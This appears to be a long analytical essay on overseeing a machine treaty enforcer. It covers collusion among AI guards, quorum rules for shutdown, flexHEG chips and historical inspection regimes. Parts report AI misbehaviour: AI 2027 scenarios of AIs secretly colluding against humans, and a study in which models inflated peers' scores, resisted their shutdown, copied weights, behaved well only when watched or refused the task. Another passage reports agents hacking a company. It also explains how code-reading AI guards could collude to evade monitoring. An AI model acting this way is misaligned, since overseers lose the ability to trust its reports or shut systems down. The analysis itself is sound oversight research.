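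One reader of Neyman's post suggested giving the watchmen completely separate jurisdictions instead of having them oversee each other. People could then move to the territory whose watchman suited them, and the reader thought war between jurisdictions would be unlikely because both would have watchmen. Separating them would avoid some clashes but remove the mutual check. Each watchman would be the last guard in its own territory, and people could escape a bad one only if it let them leave or failed to stop them.

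Another reader imagined a "Guardian Council" of AI systems and human overseers set up by a coalition of powers. The council would have to monitor its own founders constantly, because each would be tempted to evade it and seek a decisive advantage. The reader doubted that this arrangement could remain stable for long but thought it might lead to something more durable.

A third watchman could break a tie between the American and Chinese ones. With signed messages, the three could agree on the facts even if one sent false reports. But a two-to-one vote would not by itself make the outvoted watchman stand down. The other two would have to be strong enough to stop it, and its government would have to accept that they might do so.

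## Collusion between machine guards

Two watchmen strong enough to stop a third could also agree to leave each other alone. Suppose the American and Chinese watchmen have both exceeded their mandates, and each has evidence against the other. The states expect them to report it, but each may do better if both keep quiet. This would be collusion, in which guards act together against those who rely on them to check one another. Collusion is the main objection to circles of guards and to divided powers, since both depend on guards willing to expose one another.

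Collusion can look just like a shared failure from outside. A verifying system might approve an unjustified strike because it misreads a satellite image in the same way as the system that ordered it. Or it might read the image correctly and approve the strike anyway, to keep the other system from being replaced.

The remedies differ too. Cutting the link between the two systems might prevent the favour, but it would not correct the misreading. Planted violations would expose the misreading, but colluding guards could report any plants they recognised and still cover for each other on real violations.

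### What colluders need

The economist Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, studied collusion inside firms. In his example, a worker makes parts, some faulty, and the owner cannot tell which. A supervisor tests a sample and reports the number of faults. If the owner can see every payment among the three, he can get an honest report at little cost by paying the supervisor a fixed wage, which leaves no reason to lie, and basing the worker's pay on the report.

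Secret payments undo this, because the worker loses money for every reported fault and can gain by sharing some of that money with a supervisor who reports fewer. In Tirole's extreme case, where the owner observes only the delivery, the owner would do better not to hire a supervisor. If the owner later learns something about the true quality, the owner can tie the supervisor's pay to it, which makes the supervisor worth hiring again.

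Tirole expects most hidden payments to be favours, not cash. He cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and were a poor source of information about their own workshops.

Colluders need a joint gain to share, a way to reach a deal, and a way to enforce it themselves, because they can hardly ask a court to do so. A long relationship helps, since each side can withhold future favours from a partner who cheats. Tirole thinks this is one reason organisations hire outside consultants and move civil servants from post to post.

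Machine guards could meet all these conditions without money. They might gain by avoiding replacement, or by being free to finish tasks that their overseers would have stopped. They could agree to collude by exchanging messages, or one could overlook a breach and see whether the other did the same. If they worked together for years, each could later report the other as punishment for breaking the agreement.

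### Raising the price of silence

A state's bribes for silence are more expensive when there are several inspectors. Suppose a state would pay up to $1 million to hide a breach from a treaty body. If only one inspector knows about the breach, the treaty body must offer more than $1 million for a report, or the state can outbid it.

Now suppose four inspectors know, and the treaty body rewards whichever of them reports first. The state has to buy all four, and each will want at least as much as the reward. The treaty body therefore needs to offer only slightly more than:

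value of silence ÷ number of inspectors

With four inspectors, the reward is $250,000. The saving disappears if the inspectors can make binding agreements with one another. As a group they can earn only one reward, so the state could offer them a little over $250,000 to share, or about $62,500 each, to stay silent. Any one of them could earn four times as much by reporting, so this bribe works only if they can stop one another from doing so.

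*Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (Laffont and Martimort, 1999) reaches a related conclusion about regulators who might make corrupt deals with the company they regulate. Splitting tasks and the means of monitoring among several self-interested regulators can limit the harm each can do, and competition between them makes collusion easier to prevent. The result holds only if the regulators make what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which the company would accept whatever its hidden characteristics. It might not hold for a regulator who risked demanding more than some companies would pay.

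### Bargaining by reading code

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that setting AIs against one another stops working once they are capable enough to coordinate by reasoning about each other's code. He thought it hubris to expect people to stop twenty systems much smarter than them from cooperating if all twenty would do better by it.

A simple game shows how this could work. Two guards, A and B, each have evidence against the other and must decide once whether to report it. The table shows A's points, and B's position is the same.

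| | B keeps quiet | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | 3 | 0 |
| A reports B | 5 | 1 |

A gets more by reporting, whatever B does. Two self-interested guards will therefore report each other and get 1 point each, although both would have preferred the 3 points each gets if both stay silent. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and here it benefits the states.

Machine guards may be able to collude even when each would otherwise gain by reporting. Guard A could run a program that keeps quiet only if guard B's code shows that B will do the same. If B runs a similar program and each can read the other's code, neither gains by rewriting itself to report, because the other would see the change and report too. This collusion requires no messages between the guards, so rotating them or cutting their communications would not help.

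If the guards are not copies, each would have to estimate what the other will do. Let *p* be the chance that B makes the same choice as A. On average, A gets 3*p* points for silence and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) for reporting, so A does better by staying silent if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Yudkowsky describes AIs that do something similar. They simulate a range of possible partners and cooperate if they expect enough cooperation in return. He thinks people could not join such a bargain because they cannot predict the AIs well enough.

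This calculation treats A's choice as evidence of B's. If B has decided without seeing A's code, A might reason that nothing it does now can change B's decision, and so report regardless of *p*. The guards also have to be very good at predicting each other. A guard that could predict a large model from its weights would understand its partner far better than the developers did. It would also need to know that its partner was running the code it was reading.

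The guards must also have something to gain from colluding. If their aims were exactly opposed, they would have nothing to bargain over, because anything good for one would be equally bad for the other. Yudkowsky accepts this but doubts that anyone can set a trained model's aims so precisely. Ordinary rivalry is not enough to prevent collusion, because two machines that each want to control the same territory may both prefer tossing a coin for it to letting people shut them down.

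Critics replied that an AI caught deceiving people would face deletion, so each AI has a reason to confess before the others do. States could strengthen that reason by rewarding informers. If a guard got 20 points instead of 5 for reporting a silent partner, it would do better by staying silent only if it were more than about 91% sure that its partner would make the same choice. But if the guards were certain to make the same choice, no reward for reporting a silent partner would be large enough. Raising the score when both report would work better. If that score were 4 points instead of 1, the guards would no longer gain jointly by staying silent. The states might do this by promising not to replace a guard that had reported honestly, although they would have to keep some guards with a record of abuse.

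Yudkowsky did not claim to have a proof. He conceded that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked what they could do to protect the world before someone built stronger ones. A treaty that relied on such systems would have to stop anyone from building stronger ones, which is itself hard to enforce.

### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, disputed Yudkowsky's argument in 2022, saying it wrongly treats any powerful AI as a mind with lasting aims of its own. A system that answers one question and stops may have no aims for what happens afterward, so it would gain nothing by covering for another system.

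In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), which adapts part of a 2019 report, Drexler assumes for the sake of argument that individual systems might try to deceive people. He then lists the conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

| Condition | Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | There are few | There are many |
| One system refuses to collude | The rest can carry on | The whole scheme fails |
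| Histories and aims | They are similar | They differ or conflict |
| Communication | Any system can contact any other | Information flows through a few controlled channels |
| Decisions | They repeat and others can see them | Each is made once, largely out of sight |
| Knowledge of these conditions | All the systems have it | They do not share it |

Drexler argues that good engineering favours the right-hand column anyway. Developers who want a reliable answer will have several different systems propose answers and several others look for mistakes. They will also tend to use fixed models that do not remember earlier cases, and to give each model only the information it needs for its task.

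Adding critics helps most when one honest critic is enough to expose the rest. If each critic independently has an 80% chance of going along with a deception, two will both do so 64% of the time, but ten will all do so only about 11% of the time. But if the critics all have the same inclination, or can predict one another as Yudkowsky expects, the last eight may add almost no protection. Buying critics from different companies may not help much, since those companies' models often make the same mistakes.

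Drexler claims only that some arrangements of very capable systems would prevent collusion, so an example of a colluding group does not refute him. Yudkowsky makes the broader claim that any group of sufficiently capable AIs could probably coordinate. They disagree mainly about whether people can get superhuman work out of systems that have no aims beyond the task. If training tends to produce such aims regardless of what the developer wants, Drexler's design has to rely on the other conditions in the table.

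Several of those conditions would be hard for a machine enforcer to meet. It has to keep a record of a suspicious truck from one month to the next, its parts must share data within minutes, and they will deal with one another repeatedly. The conditions would be even harder to meet for the American and Chinese watchmen, because there would be only two of them and each would watch everything the other did.

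Drexler would also have people choose between plans, with competing AI systems advising them. That is a reasonable way to use AI for verification or to find flaws in a proposed strike, but it would make the machine an adviser rather than an enforcer.

### Consensus-1

In two scenarios connected with the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, AIs bargain with one another and then design a machine called Consensus-1 to enforce a treaty.

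*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, "slowdown" and "race". In the race ending, an American company's AI, Agent-4, secretly builds its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims instead of the company's. The leading Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, also has aims its makers did not intend, and they differ from Agent-4's. The American and Chinese AIs agree to support each other's interests against humans, while each urges its own country to arm against the other.

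By 2029 both countries have vast arsenals, and their AIs propose that the two governments replace both AIs with Consensus-1, a system they would design together and whose goal would be for America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch the United States make the switch. But Consensus-1 has inherited its designers' aims, and with no rival left to oppose it, it waits until 2030 and then kills almost everyone.

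*AI 2027* also describes an honest version of the same idea, which assumes that superintelligent machines can be reliably aligned. Two governments could then have a machine built to obey their treaty and let it gradually replace their existing systems. If one side broke the treaty when the replacement was 30% complete, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's.

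*AI 2027* concludes that neither side would need to trust the other. This is less true at the start of the replacement, when a government that broke the deal would face very little resistance at home. At every stage, both governments would also have to trust whoever aligned the machine.

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) adds an American AI called Elara-3 that does have the aims its makers intended. When doubts arise about Agent-4, the US president orders the two machines to evaluate each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is working against people, and Agent-4 casts suspicion on Elara-3 in return. The human scientists find the results ambiguous, so they cannot be sure which machine to believe, even though the two are not colluding.

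The president shuts Agent-4 down, but copies survive abroad. Agent-4 and the Chinese AI, now called Deep-2, gain control of enough weapons to threaten a catastrophic war, then offer Elara-3 a settlement. Deep-2 will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Consensus-1 will enforce both this division and a public treaty limiting AI development.

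| | *AI 2027*, race ending | The 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs Consensus-1 | The leading American and Chinese AIs | Agent-4, Deep-2 and Elara-3 |
| What the public hears | It will help everyone flourish | It will enforce limits on AI |
| Whose aims it serves | Its two designers' | Those of all three designers, through the secret division of space |
| Who knows | Apparently no government | Elara-3 tells the White House |
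| What people can check | That it has replaced the old AI | Which chips run it, and whether data centres are training AI |
| What happens to people | Nearly all die | They survive but lose three-quarters of space |

In both stories people can inspect the hardware but not the machine's aims. Even the three designers in the 2026 scenario are not entirely sure that they have built their bargain into Consensus-1. The AI Futures Project says world leaders accept it anyway because they think the treaty is narrower than it is, because the AIs can easily trick them, and because they have few alternatives to war.

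Consensus-1 also gives the colluding machines a way to enforce their bargain. Agent-4 and Deep-2 can rely on each other at first because neither could seize power alone. Their deal with Elara-3 lacks this protection because either side might become strong enough to break it. They need an enforcer, and the treaty gives governments a reason to build one. Yudkowsky's AIs would not need an enforcer if they could predict one another well enough.

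These are thought experiments, not evidence that AIs would behave this way, because the writers chose the machines' aims and abilities. The second story also does not independently support the first. Its author borrowed Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems, and did not know whether this showed something about the world or a lack of imagination. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, commented that events in the 2026 scenario seemed a bit too fast and too optimistic.

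### Do models report on one another honestly?

Tests on real models can at least show whether a machine will give another machine a bad report when it deserves one. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter and colleagues (2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave each model office tasks in which following instructions would lead to the loss of another AI agent, its "peer".

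In one task, the model marked twenty of the peer's answers. Company policy was to shut down any agent that scored below a threshold. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* gives this threshold as 80 or 90, depending on the version. The peer's true score was always below it. In another task, the model had to clear files from a server that held the peer's weights.

Dawn Song, the computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that nobody asked the model to protect the peer. The model learned about its past dealings with the peer from a company file, its instructions or a stored memory. Whichever source was used described the peer as a good, mixed or bad colleague, with a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

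All eight models sometimes protected the peer by inflating its marks, interfering with its shutdown, trying to save its weights, or following the rules only when they expected someone to be watching. They did this even for peers they recognised as uncooperative, but more often for cooperative ones. The highest rate in the study, for a cooperative peer, was 99%, but typical rates were lower.

*Peer Preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication, repeated the main tests on five of the models, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and type of peer. In most tasks, models again did more for better colleagues, but the rates were less stable. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within ten percentage points of the original figures, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than twenty. When the original researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash again, they could not reproduce their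 own figures. The rates vary too much for states to use them to calculate how often a machine overseer would cover for an enforcer.

The original researchers suggested that models might have picked up the behaviour from human writing, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. They also suggested "something resembling AI solidarity" as a possible explanation, according to another Fortune (2026) article. The replication tested this by replacing the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired for a low score. Across four models, it found no significant difference in how much the models protected the human and the AI.

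This is evidence against a special loyalty among machines, but it raises a different problem for a treaty. A model that slants its reports to protect anyone they would harm might also understate a state's breach if it had information that the report would lead to an attack.

Some models seemed to break the rules knowingly. In 99% of the cases where Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, misbehaved, its written reasoning mentioned a conflict with its instructions and included a justification. Another AI model classified this reasoning, and a model's written reasoning may not be the true cause of its behaviour. But the result suggests that the bad reports were not just honest mistakes.

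It is unclear whether better models will protect their peers less. In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally did, though not at every step up in size. Longer reasoning increased peer protection in Gemini 3 Flash but reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

Training may also change the form of the misconduct without making it rarer. The replication tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, at three stages of its later training. The combined rate of misconduct hardly changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. Attempts to save the peer's weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8%, but behaving well only when watched rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A developer who checked only for attempts to save weights would have thought the training had reduced misconduct overall.

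None of this is full collusion, because only one machine acts, and its peer offers nothing and does nothing in return. But a supervisor that covers for others without a bribe could be harder to control than a corrupt one. The calculation for the four inspectors assumes that each must be bribed to keep quiet. If each would keep quiet without a bribe, adding inspectors does not increase the total bribe needed, and the states need inspectors with different inclinations.

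There is some sign that machines will also help one another outside experiments. The replication mentions a recent incident in which OpenAI's internal agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents were not guards assigned to check one another, but they had set up a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another.

Tirole's remedy of short relationships may help with machines too, since the models did more for peers they had worked well with. States could rotate the overseers, erase their memories between cases and hide from them which machine they were judging. This would probably reduce the favouritism but not end it, because the models also protected peers they had reason to dislike.

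Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 sometimes openly refused to do the task because they considered the shutdown unethical. An open refusal is better than a false report because people then know they need another assessor. But if a treaty allowed the states to shut down an enforcer only after a machine overseer had given it a failing assessment, a refusal would protect the enforcer as effectively as a false report.

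## States as guards of the machine

States could decide for themselves whether to shut down an enforcer, instead of leaving the decision to another machine. The enforcer and the states would police each other, in a circle like James Mill's.

### Voters who can dismiss the police

Hurwicz describes how this can work inside a country. Suppose a law protects citizens from dangerous people, but the officials who enforce it are corrupt and so are their supervisors. If the supervisors are elected, the citizens can vote them out. That makes the citizens guards at the third level, even though the officials at the first level still police them. Voting out one supervisor may be enough to deter the next from corruption. This doesn't require anyone to be especially honest, because the voters want protection and the supervisor wants to keep the job.

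Hurwicz assumes that people can vote freely, and his example also depends on lawbreakers being a minority. A burglar who would like to abolish the police has one vote among millions, and most other voters want burglars caught. Hurwicz mentions Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a law that nobody ever enforced effectively, and says that success depends partly on what people think of a law's aim. If enough of the people subject to a rule want to break it, they are poor judges of whoever enforces it.

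A treaty might have only two members that matter, so a single offender could be half of the states guarding the machine. The threat of dismissal may also do little to deter a machine, so the states would have to notice and stop each abuse.

### Agreeing on what counts as abuse

Governments that all want to stop an abuse may still fail to, because each is waiting for the others. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of citizens' rights as a coordination problem among citizens. Limits on officials last only if respecting them is in the officials' own interest. Citizens can make it so by resisting together, but their situations differ, and they find it hard to settle those differences without someone to organise them.

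Suppose stopping a machine takes two states, and each state that tries loses 1 point. The machine wrongly shuts down data centres in Brazil and India, and each country loses 8 points unless they stop it. The table shows Brazil's result.

| | India resists | India waits |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil resists | −1 | −9 |
| Brazil waits | −8 | −8 |

Brazil should resist if it expects India to resist, and wait if it expects India to wait. India's position is the same, so both could put up with the abuse indefinitely although they would be better off ending it.

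Cooperation is harder still if the machine harms only Brazil. India would lose 1 point by helping and gain nothing immediately. Its reason to help is that it may need Brazil later. Helping today could save India 7 points in a future crisis (the 8 it would otherwise lose, minus the 1 it would lose by resisting), but only if Brazil would return the favour. Helping is therefore worthwhile if India thinks it has more than a one-in-seven chance of being the next victim. A great power whose engineers helped build the machine might think its own chance is much lower and stay out.

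Governments also have to agree on which acts count as abuses. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that people who punish wrongdoing without a central authority need a shared scheme for classifying what is punishable. If an institution can announce what the scheme requires, changing the rules can change behaviour. They expect this to work only if the institution has qualities such as clarity, openness and stability. They say they do not yet know how to build a legal order where none exists, which is roughly the position states would be in with a new machine.

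The wording of the treaty could help governments agree on whether a violation has occurred. If the rule prohibited attacks on any site not on an agreed list, every government could apply it and reach the same answer within hours. A rule against disproportionate force would probably divide them along existing alliance lines. It would also help if inspectors announced violations to all the governments at once, because each would know that the others had heard.

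### The stop-or-bind dilemma

If each state has a switch that stops the machine, a cheating state can use its switch to escape enforcement. Under a missile treaty, for example, a government could build illegal launchers in secret and turn off enforcement the day before it rolled them out. But if no state has a switch, nobody guards the machine, and it could go on destroying legal launchers that it had misclassified as illegal.

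A rule that stops a state from voting when the machine accuses it would exclude the government most certain to object to a wrongful attack, because a machine that attacks an innocent state will normally have accused it of something. If the treaty had only two powers, the accused state's rival would decide alone.

Voters escape the dilemma because no single voter can dismiss an official. States could copy this arrangement by requiring several governments to act together. The number required is the quorum, and the trade-off in choosing it is easy to calculate.

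### Working out the quorum

Let *n* be the number of states and *q* the number that must agree to stop the machine. Two groups might misuse their votes. Offenders want the machine off so they can break the treaty. Beneficiaries want it left on when it abuses its power, because the abuse helps them.

Offenders can stop a properly working machine only if they have *q* votes. The arrangement therefore withstands up to *q* − 1 of them.

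Suppose the machine has gone wrong and *b* beneficiaries refuse to stop it. The other *n* − *b* states can stop it only if they number at least *q*. The arrangement therefore withstands up to *n* − *q* beneficiaries.

Adding the two limits gives:

(*q* − 1) + (*n* − *q*) = *n* − 1

The total does not depend on the quorum. Raising the quorum by one lets the machine withstand one more offender and one fewer beneficiary.

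| States | Quorum to stop the machine | Offenders it withstands | Beneficiaries it withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Two powers are too few to withstand one offender and one beneficiary, whatever the quorum, but three powers can do so with a quorum of two. In general, withstanding *f* of each takes at least 2*f* + 1 states, and the quorum must be *f* + 1 if there are exactly 2*f* + 1. Guards who must agree through unsigned messages need 3*f* + 1. These numbers hold even if the same states are offenders in one crisis and beneficiaries in another, because only one of the two groups is a danger at any given time, depending on whether the machine should be on or off.

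An agreement between the United States and China alone would therefore have to leave one danger unaddressed. A third voter solves the problem in theory, but only if it decides independently. Suppose five states set a quorum of three, and three of them are close allies. The allies can switch the machine off whenever one of them cheats, and if the machine abuses its power in their favour, the other two states cannot stop it. The safeguard depends on how many states decide independently, and that number may be close to two when international tensions are high.

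### What the count leaves out

The calculation assumes that every honest state votes to stop an abuse. With five states and a quorum of three, if one state benefits from the abuse, four honest states remain. But if two of those four are too unsure or frightened to vote for the motion, it fails.

States could reverse the default, so that the machine runs only while enough of them keep renewing its permission. If *k* of the *n* states must renew, the machine stops when *n* − *k* + 1 fail to. With five states and three renewals needed, it still takes three states to stop the machine, but a government that hesitates now counts as one of them. This helps against abuse, but it also helps offenders, who could shut the machine down by intimidating a few governments or jamming their messages.

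A vote by three governments to stop the machine also has no effect if the machine can ignore it, for instance by stealing the codes that its weapons need. Hampton points out that rulers depend on others to carry out their orders, but this helps the governments only if the machine depends on someone too.

Even a machine that obeys a quorum of governments could destroy a launcher before they had met. A quorum is therefore better suited to ending a pattern of abuse than to preventing a single mistaken strike. It also does not stop an offender from leaving the machine running and feeding it false images.

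### The veto quarrel of 1946

States argued over much the same dilemma at the start of the nuclear age. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security. The United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of those it had, but only after the system was working.

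Baruch insisted on punishment for violators, and he wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over it. "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", he told the commission. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with a plan that reversed Baruch's order by putting disarmament first. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and the permanent members would keep their veto.

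A veto over punishment would have let any permanent member that built a bomb protect itself. But the Soviet Union had reason to fear a system without the veto. The United States could usually count on a majority in the United Nations, and that majority would have decided whether the Soviet Union had cheated. Because the many member states formed roughly two blocs on this issue, no voting rule could have protected each bloc from the other.

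Dean Acheson, the American official who had chaired an earlier study of atomic control, thought Baruch's demand was a mistake because punishing a great power would mean war whether or not it had a veto. The demand therefore added little except another reason for Moscow to refuse. In December the commission approved a report based on the American plan, ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet consent and never got it. The veto was perhaps not the largest obstacle, since Stalin was already building a bomb and the Americans would not give theirs up first.

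A machine enforcer strong enough to disarm a great power without a war would answer Acheson's objection. It would also make the Soviet fear more reasonable, because a state that lost the vote could no longer protect itself with its own army.

### Inspectors who worked for one member

States can misuse a guard without winning a vote. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had few staff of its own, so it relied on experts lent by governments. Because Iraq was hiding weapons and records, UNSCOM also relied on intelligence from the United States and others.

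Iraq repeatedly accused the inspectors of spying. In January 1999 US officials told *The New York Times* that American spies had worked undercover on the inspection teams. *The Washington Post* reported in March that the United States had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the system that carried UNSCOM's video from monitored sites, and had used it to listen to the Iraqi military without telling the commission.

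The inspectors had already left in December 1998, shortly before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. No UN weapons inspectors were allowed back to resume that work until November 2002. Iraq's complaint about spying was true, but Iraq had obstructed the inspectors for years and would have complained anyway, so it is hard to say how much the spying contributed to the breakdown. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body whose inspectors were on the UN's payroll.

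*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites UNSCOM as a precedent for using force after a state defies inspectors. UNSCOM is equally a precedent for an inspected state finding that one of the overseers was using the inspectors for its own purposes.

A reader of *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggested that a machine inspector might be better than a person, because its owners could erase everything it had learned except the official report. Another reader replied that once states accepted intrusive searches for one purpose, they would be tempted to use them for others. The UNSCOM equipment also shows that erasing the inspector's memory does not help if somebody has attached a listening device to its cameras. The host would need to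 examine the whole system, including the links that carry the data home.

### Who can change the rules inside a chip

A state that cannot stop a machine might still get what it wants by changing the machine's instructions. Engineers have worked through this problem for a simpler enforcer, an AI chip that blocks forbidden uses of itself. *Part III* of a series of reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), describes how states could use such chips. Each chip would contain a small extra processor, in a tamper-resistant casing, to monitor and restrict what the chip does. For example, the chip might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

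The chip would accept new rules only if they carried the digital signatures of designated approvers, probably major states or groups of states. In the basic design, every approver must sign. This makes it hard for any one approver to push through a rule that serves its own interests. But it also lets the approver least worried about a danger block any new protection against it, and adding approvers makes agreement slower.

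The alternative is to let *k* of the *n* votes decide. Aarne and Petrie warn that a majority could then pass a rule that slowed down the type of chip one state relied on, or forced a leading developer to share its technology. A major state would want enough votes to block such rules alone, which takes *n* − *k* + 1 votes rather than the *n* − *k* they give. If four votes out of five are enough to pass a rule, for example, a state needs two votes to block it.

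Rules would also expire, perhaps every three months, so that owners had to install updates. If the approvers could not agree on a replacement, all the chips would lock. One approver could exploit this by refusing to sign until the others made concessions. An approver that had secretly found a way around the restrictions on its own chips could gain even more, because its refusal would disable everyone's chips but its own.

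Aarne and Petrie suggest letting some of the approvers extend the old rules. If one signature is enough, a state that has agreed to stricter rules could secretly extend the looser ones for its own data centres. If two of three approvers must sign, one state cannot do that or lock everyone's chips alone, but two together can do either. The machine's off switch involves the same trade-off, and again three voters are better than two. Aarne and Petrie also discuss technical safeguards, such as numbering each approver's signatures so that no approver can secretly approve two conflicting sets of rules.

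A baseline set of rules could make these conflicts less severe by letting chips whose rules had expired still run small computations, or models the states had already accepted as safe. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights, although they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

How many offenders should states expect? Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of two powers, in which keeping the agreement is worth 1 and losing a race for AI dominance is worth nothing. Breaking the agreement first is worth:

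value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance of winning after cheating first

If winning is worth 1.5 and the first to cheat has a 75% chance of winning, a government does better to comply once the chance of catastrophe is above about 11%. (Aarne and Petrie put the figure at roughly 10%.) A government that valued winning at 3 would prefer to comply only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 56%. The restraint therefore depends heavily on how much leaders value winning and how likely they think catastrophe is, which other governments can only guess.

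Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one with rules built into the chips. If one side cheats on a verification agreement, the other can immediately drop its own restraints, whereas built-in rules may still bind the honest side after the cheater has escaped them. This is a serious argument against any enforcer that binds states tightly, because tighter restraints increase what a state gains from being the only one to escape.

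### A council of two

The MIRI draft leaves enforcement to people. An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body under it would coordinate monitoring. MIRI's *Summary* says that the council might never add members. The conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that a small council reflects where power lies and makes the treaty easier to adapt, because fewer states have to approve changes.

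The council decides by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body. In an emergency, the body's director-general can tighten limits on AI training for thirty days without waiting for the council. After that the new limits lapse unless both powers agree.

The veto extends to inspections. Any party may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, but the council must approve it by consensus. The United States and China could therefore each block inspections of their own sites. A single council member can stop collective enforcement, even when that member is the offender.

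The draft makes up for this by letting states act alone. American and Chinese intelligence agencies would run their own verification, and the technical body would have to give both governments all its information. A party with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could take "protective actions", from sabotage to military strikes, if they were necessary and proportionate. The other parties would promise not to retaliate against such actions. The council would review each action afterwards, but since it works by consensus, the attacking country could presumably block a finding against itself.

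An offender can thus veto action by the council, but it cannot veto bombing by its rival. This answers the stop-or-bind dilemma, though largely by returning to the situation the treaty was supposed to improve, in which each great power relies on its own judgement and the other's fear of war. A small country formally has the same right, but it could hardly use it against either of them.

The commentary on the draft mentions a more mechanical option, in which the two powers install switches in each other's data centres so that either can permanently shut down the other's chips. This would avoid the need for a military strike, but a government could also use its switch to cripple an innocent rival. MIRI's researchers chose to leave this option out of the draft.

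### Which powers count as major

Under Neyman's rule in *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, only a consensus of the major powers can amend the watchman's duties or retire it, which is the highest possible quorum. If there were five major powers, four offenders could not weaken or retire the machine without the fifth's consent. But if the machine began to favour one of the five, that government could keep it running against the wishes of the rest of the world. The procedure matters most if the machine is less well aligned than Neyman assumes.

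The veto may become more valuable over time. Another reader of Neyman's post observed that negotiations over ending the arrangement would depend on what each side could do if the talks failed. Today the last resort is war. Under the watchman, a government that wanted change could not threaten war, so one that preferred the status quo could simply wait.

Neyman does not want the rules to name the United States and China, because they may not be important in 10 or 100 years. He compares living under such rules to living today under an old treaty that gave the Vatican significant power. But if the rules name no one, somebody has to decide which powers are major. If the watchman decides, it chooses its own overseers, and it could avoid being shut down by recognizing one more major power that was happy with it.

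A formula based on population or economic output would leave less to judgement, but the machine could still influence the result. Neyman suggests that the watchman might earn money in the world economy to pay for its own improvement, and a machine with a large enough role in the economy could affect which countries qualified. States could reduce the risk by having a separate body apply the formula, though they would then have to trust that body.

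FlexHEG chips have the opposite problem. Their makers would build in the approvers' public keys, the codes used to check signatures, during assembly. This would prevent anyone from quietly changing who the approvers were, but a country that became powerful later might have no vote unless the existing approvers gave it one.

### States and people without a vote

Most countries would be under the enforcer's authority but have little control over it. Under the MIRI draft, parties outside the council can attend review conferences every three years and can recommend amendments, but the council need not adopt them. States that never join cannot legitimately own large clusters of AI chips, and they too may face protective actions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, yet the draft suggests that it could declare itself bound without becoming a party, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation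 Treaty.

Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states a joint vote as a single approver. This could make the system fairer, and it would give an agreement between the United States and China the third voter it otherwise lacks. A quorum of two would then withstand one offender or one beneficiary.

The group would need its own voting rule, which would involve the same trade-off. If it had 150 members and decided by simple majority, a great power that won over 76 of them through aid or threats would control two of the three votes. If the group needed 100 members to agree before it voted to stop the machine, a great power would find that vote harder to win, but 51 members could keep the group from voting to stop an abuse. Smaller states are not natural allies of one another, and many depend on one of the two great powers for trade or protection.

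A government may also vote differently from how its people would. Hurwicz's circle works because citizens vote freely, and here it includes them only where they can dismiss the government that votes on the machine. A dictator might vote to keep an abusive enforcer because it protected him from invasion, and his subjects would have no vote on either him or the machine.

People not yet born cannot vote in any country. Neyman imagines that in 1700 the major powers gave England the rest of the galaxy in exchange for parts of Canada. He thinks nobody should respect such a treaty today, because those powers did not represent people now alive and did not understand what they were giving away. He uses the example to argue against early claims to space, but his objection applies equally to a few governments that give a machine lasting power over everyone and keep the right to change it for themselves.

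If the machine's authority expired after twenty years unless the states renewed it, later governments that had seen how it behaved could decide whether to keep it. As with the rules on the chips, though, a government planning to cheat could wait for the deadline and refuse to renew it.
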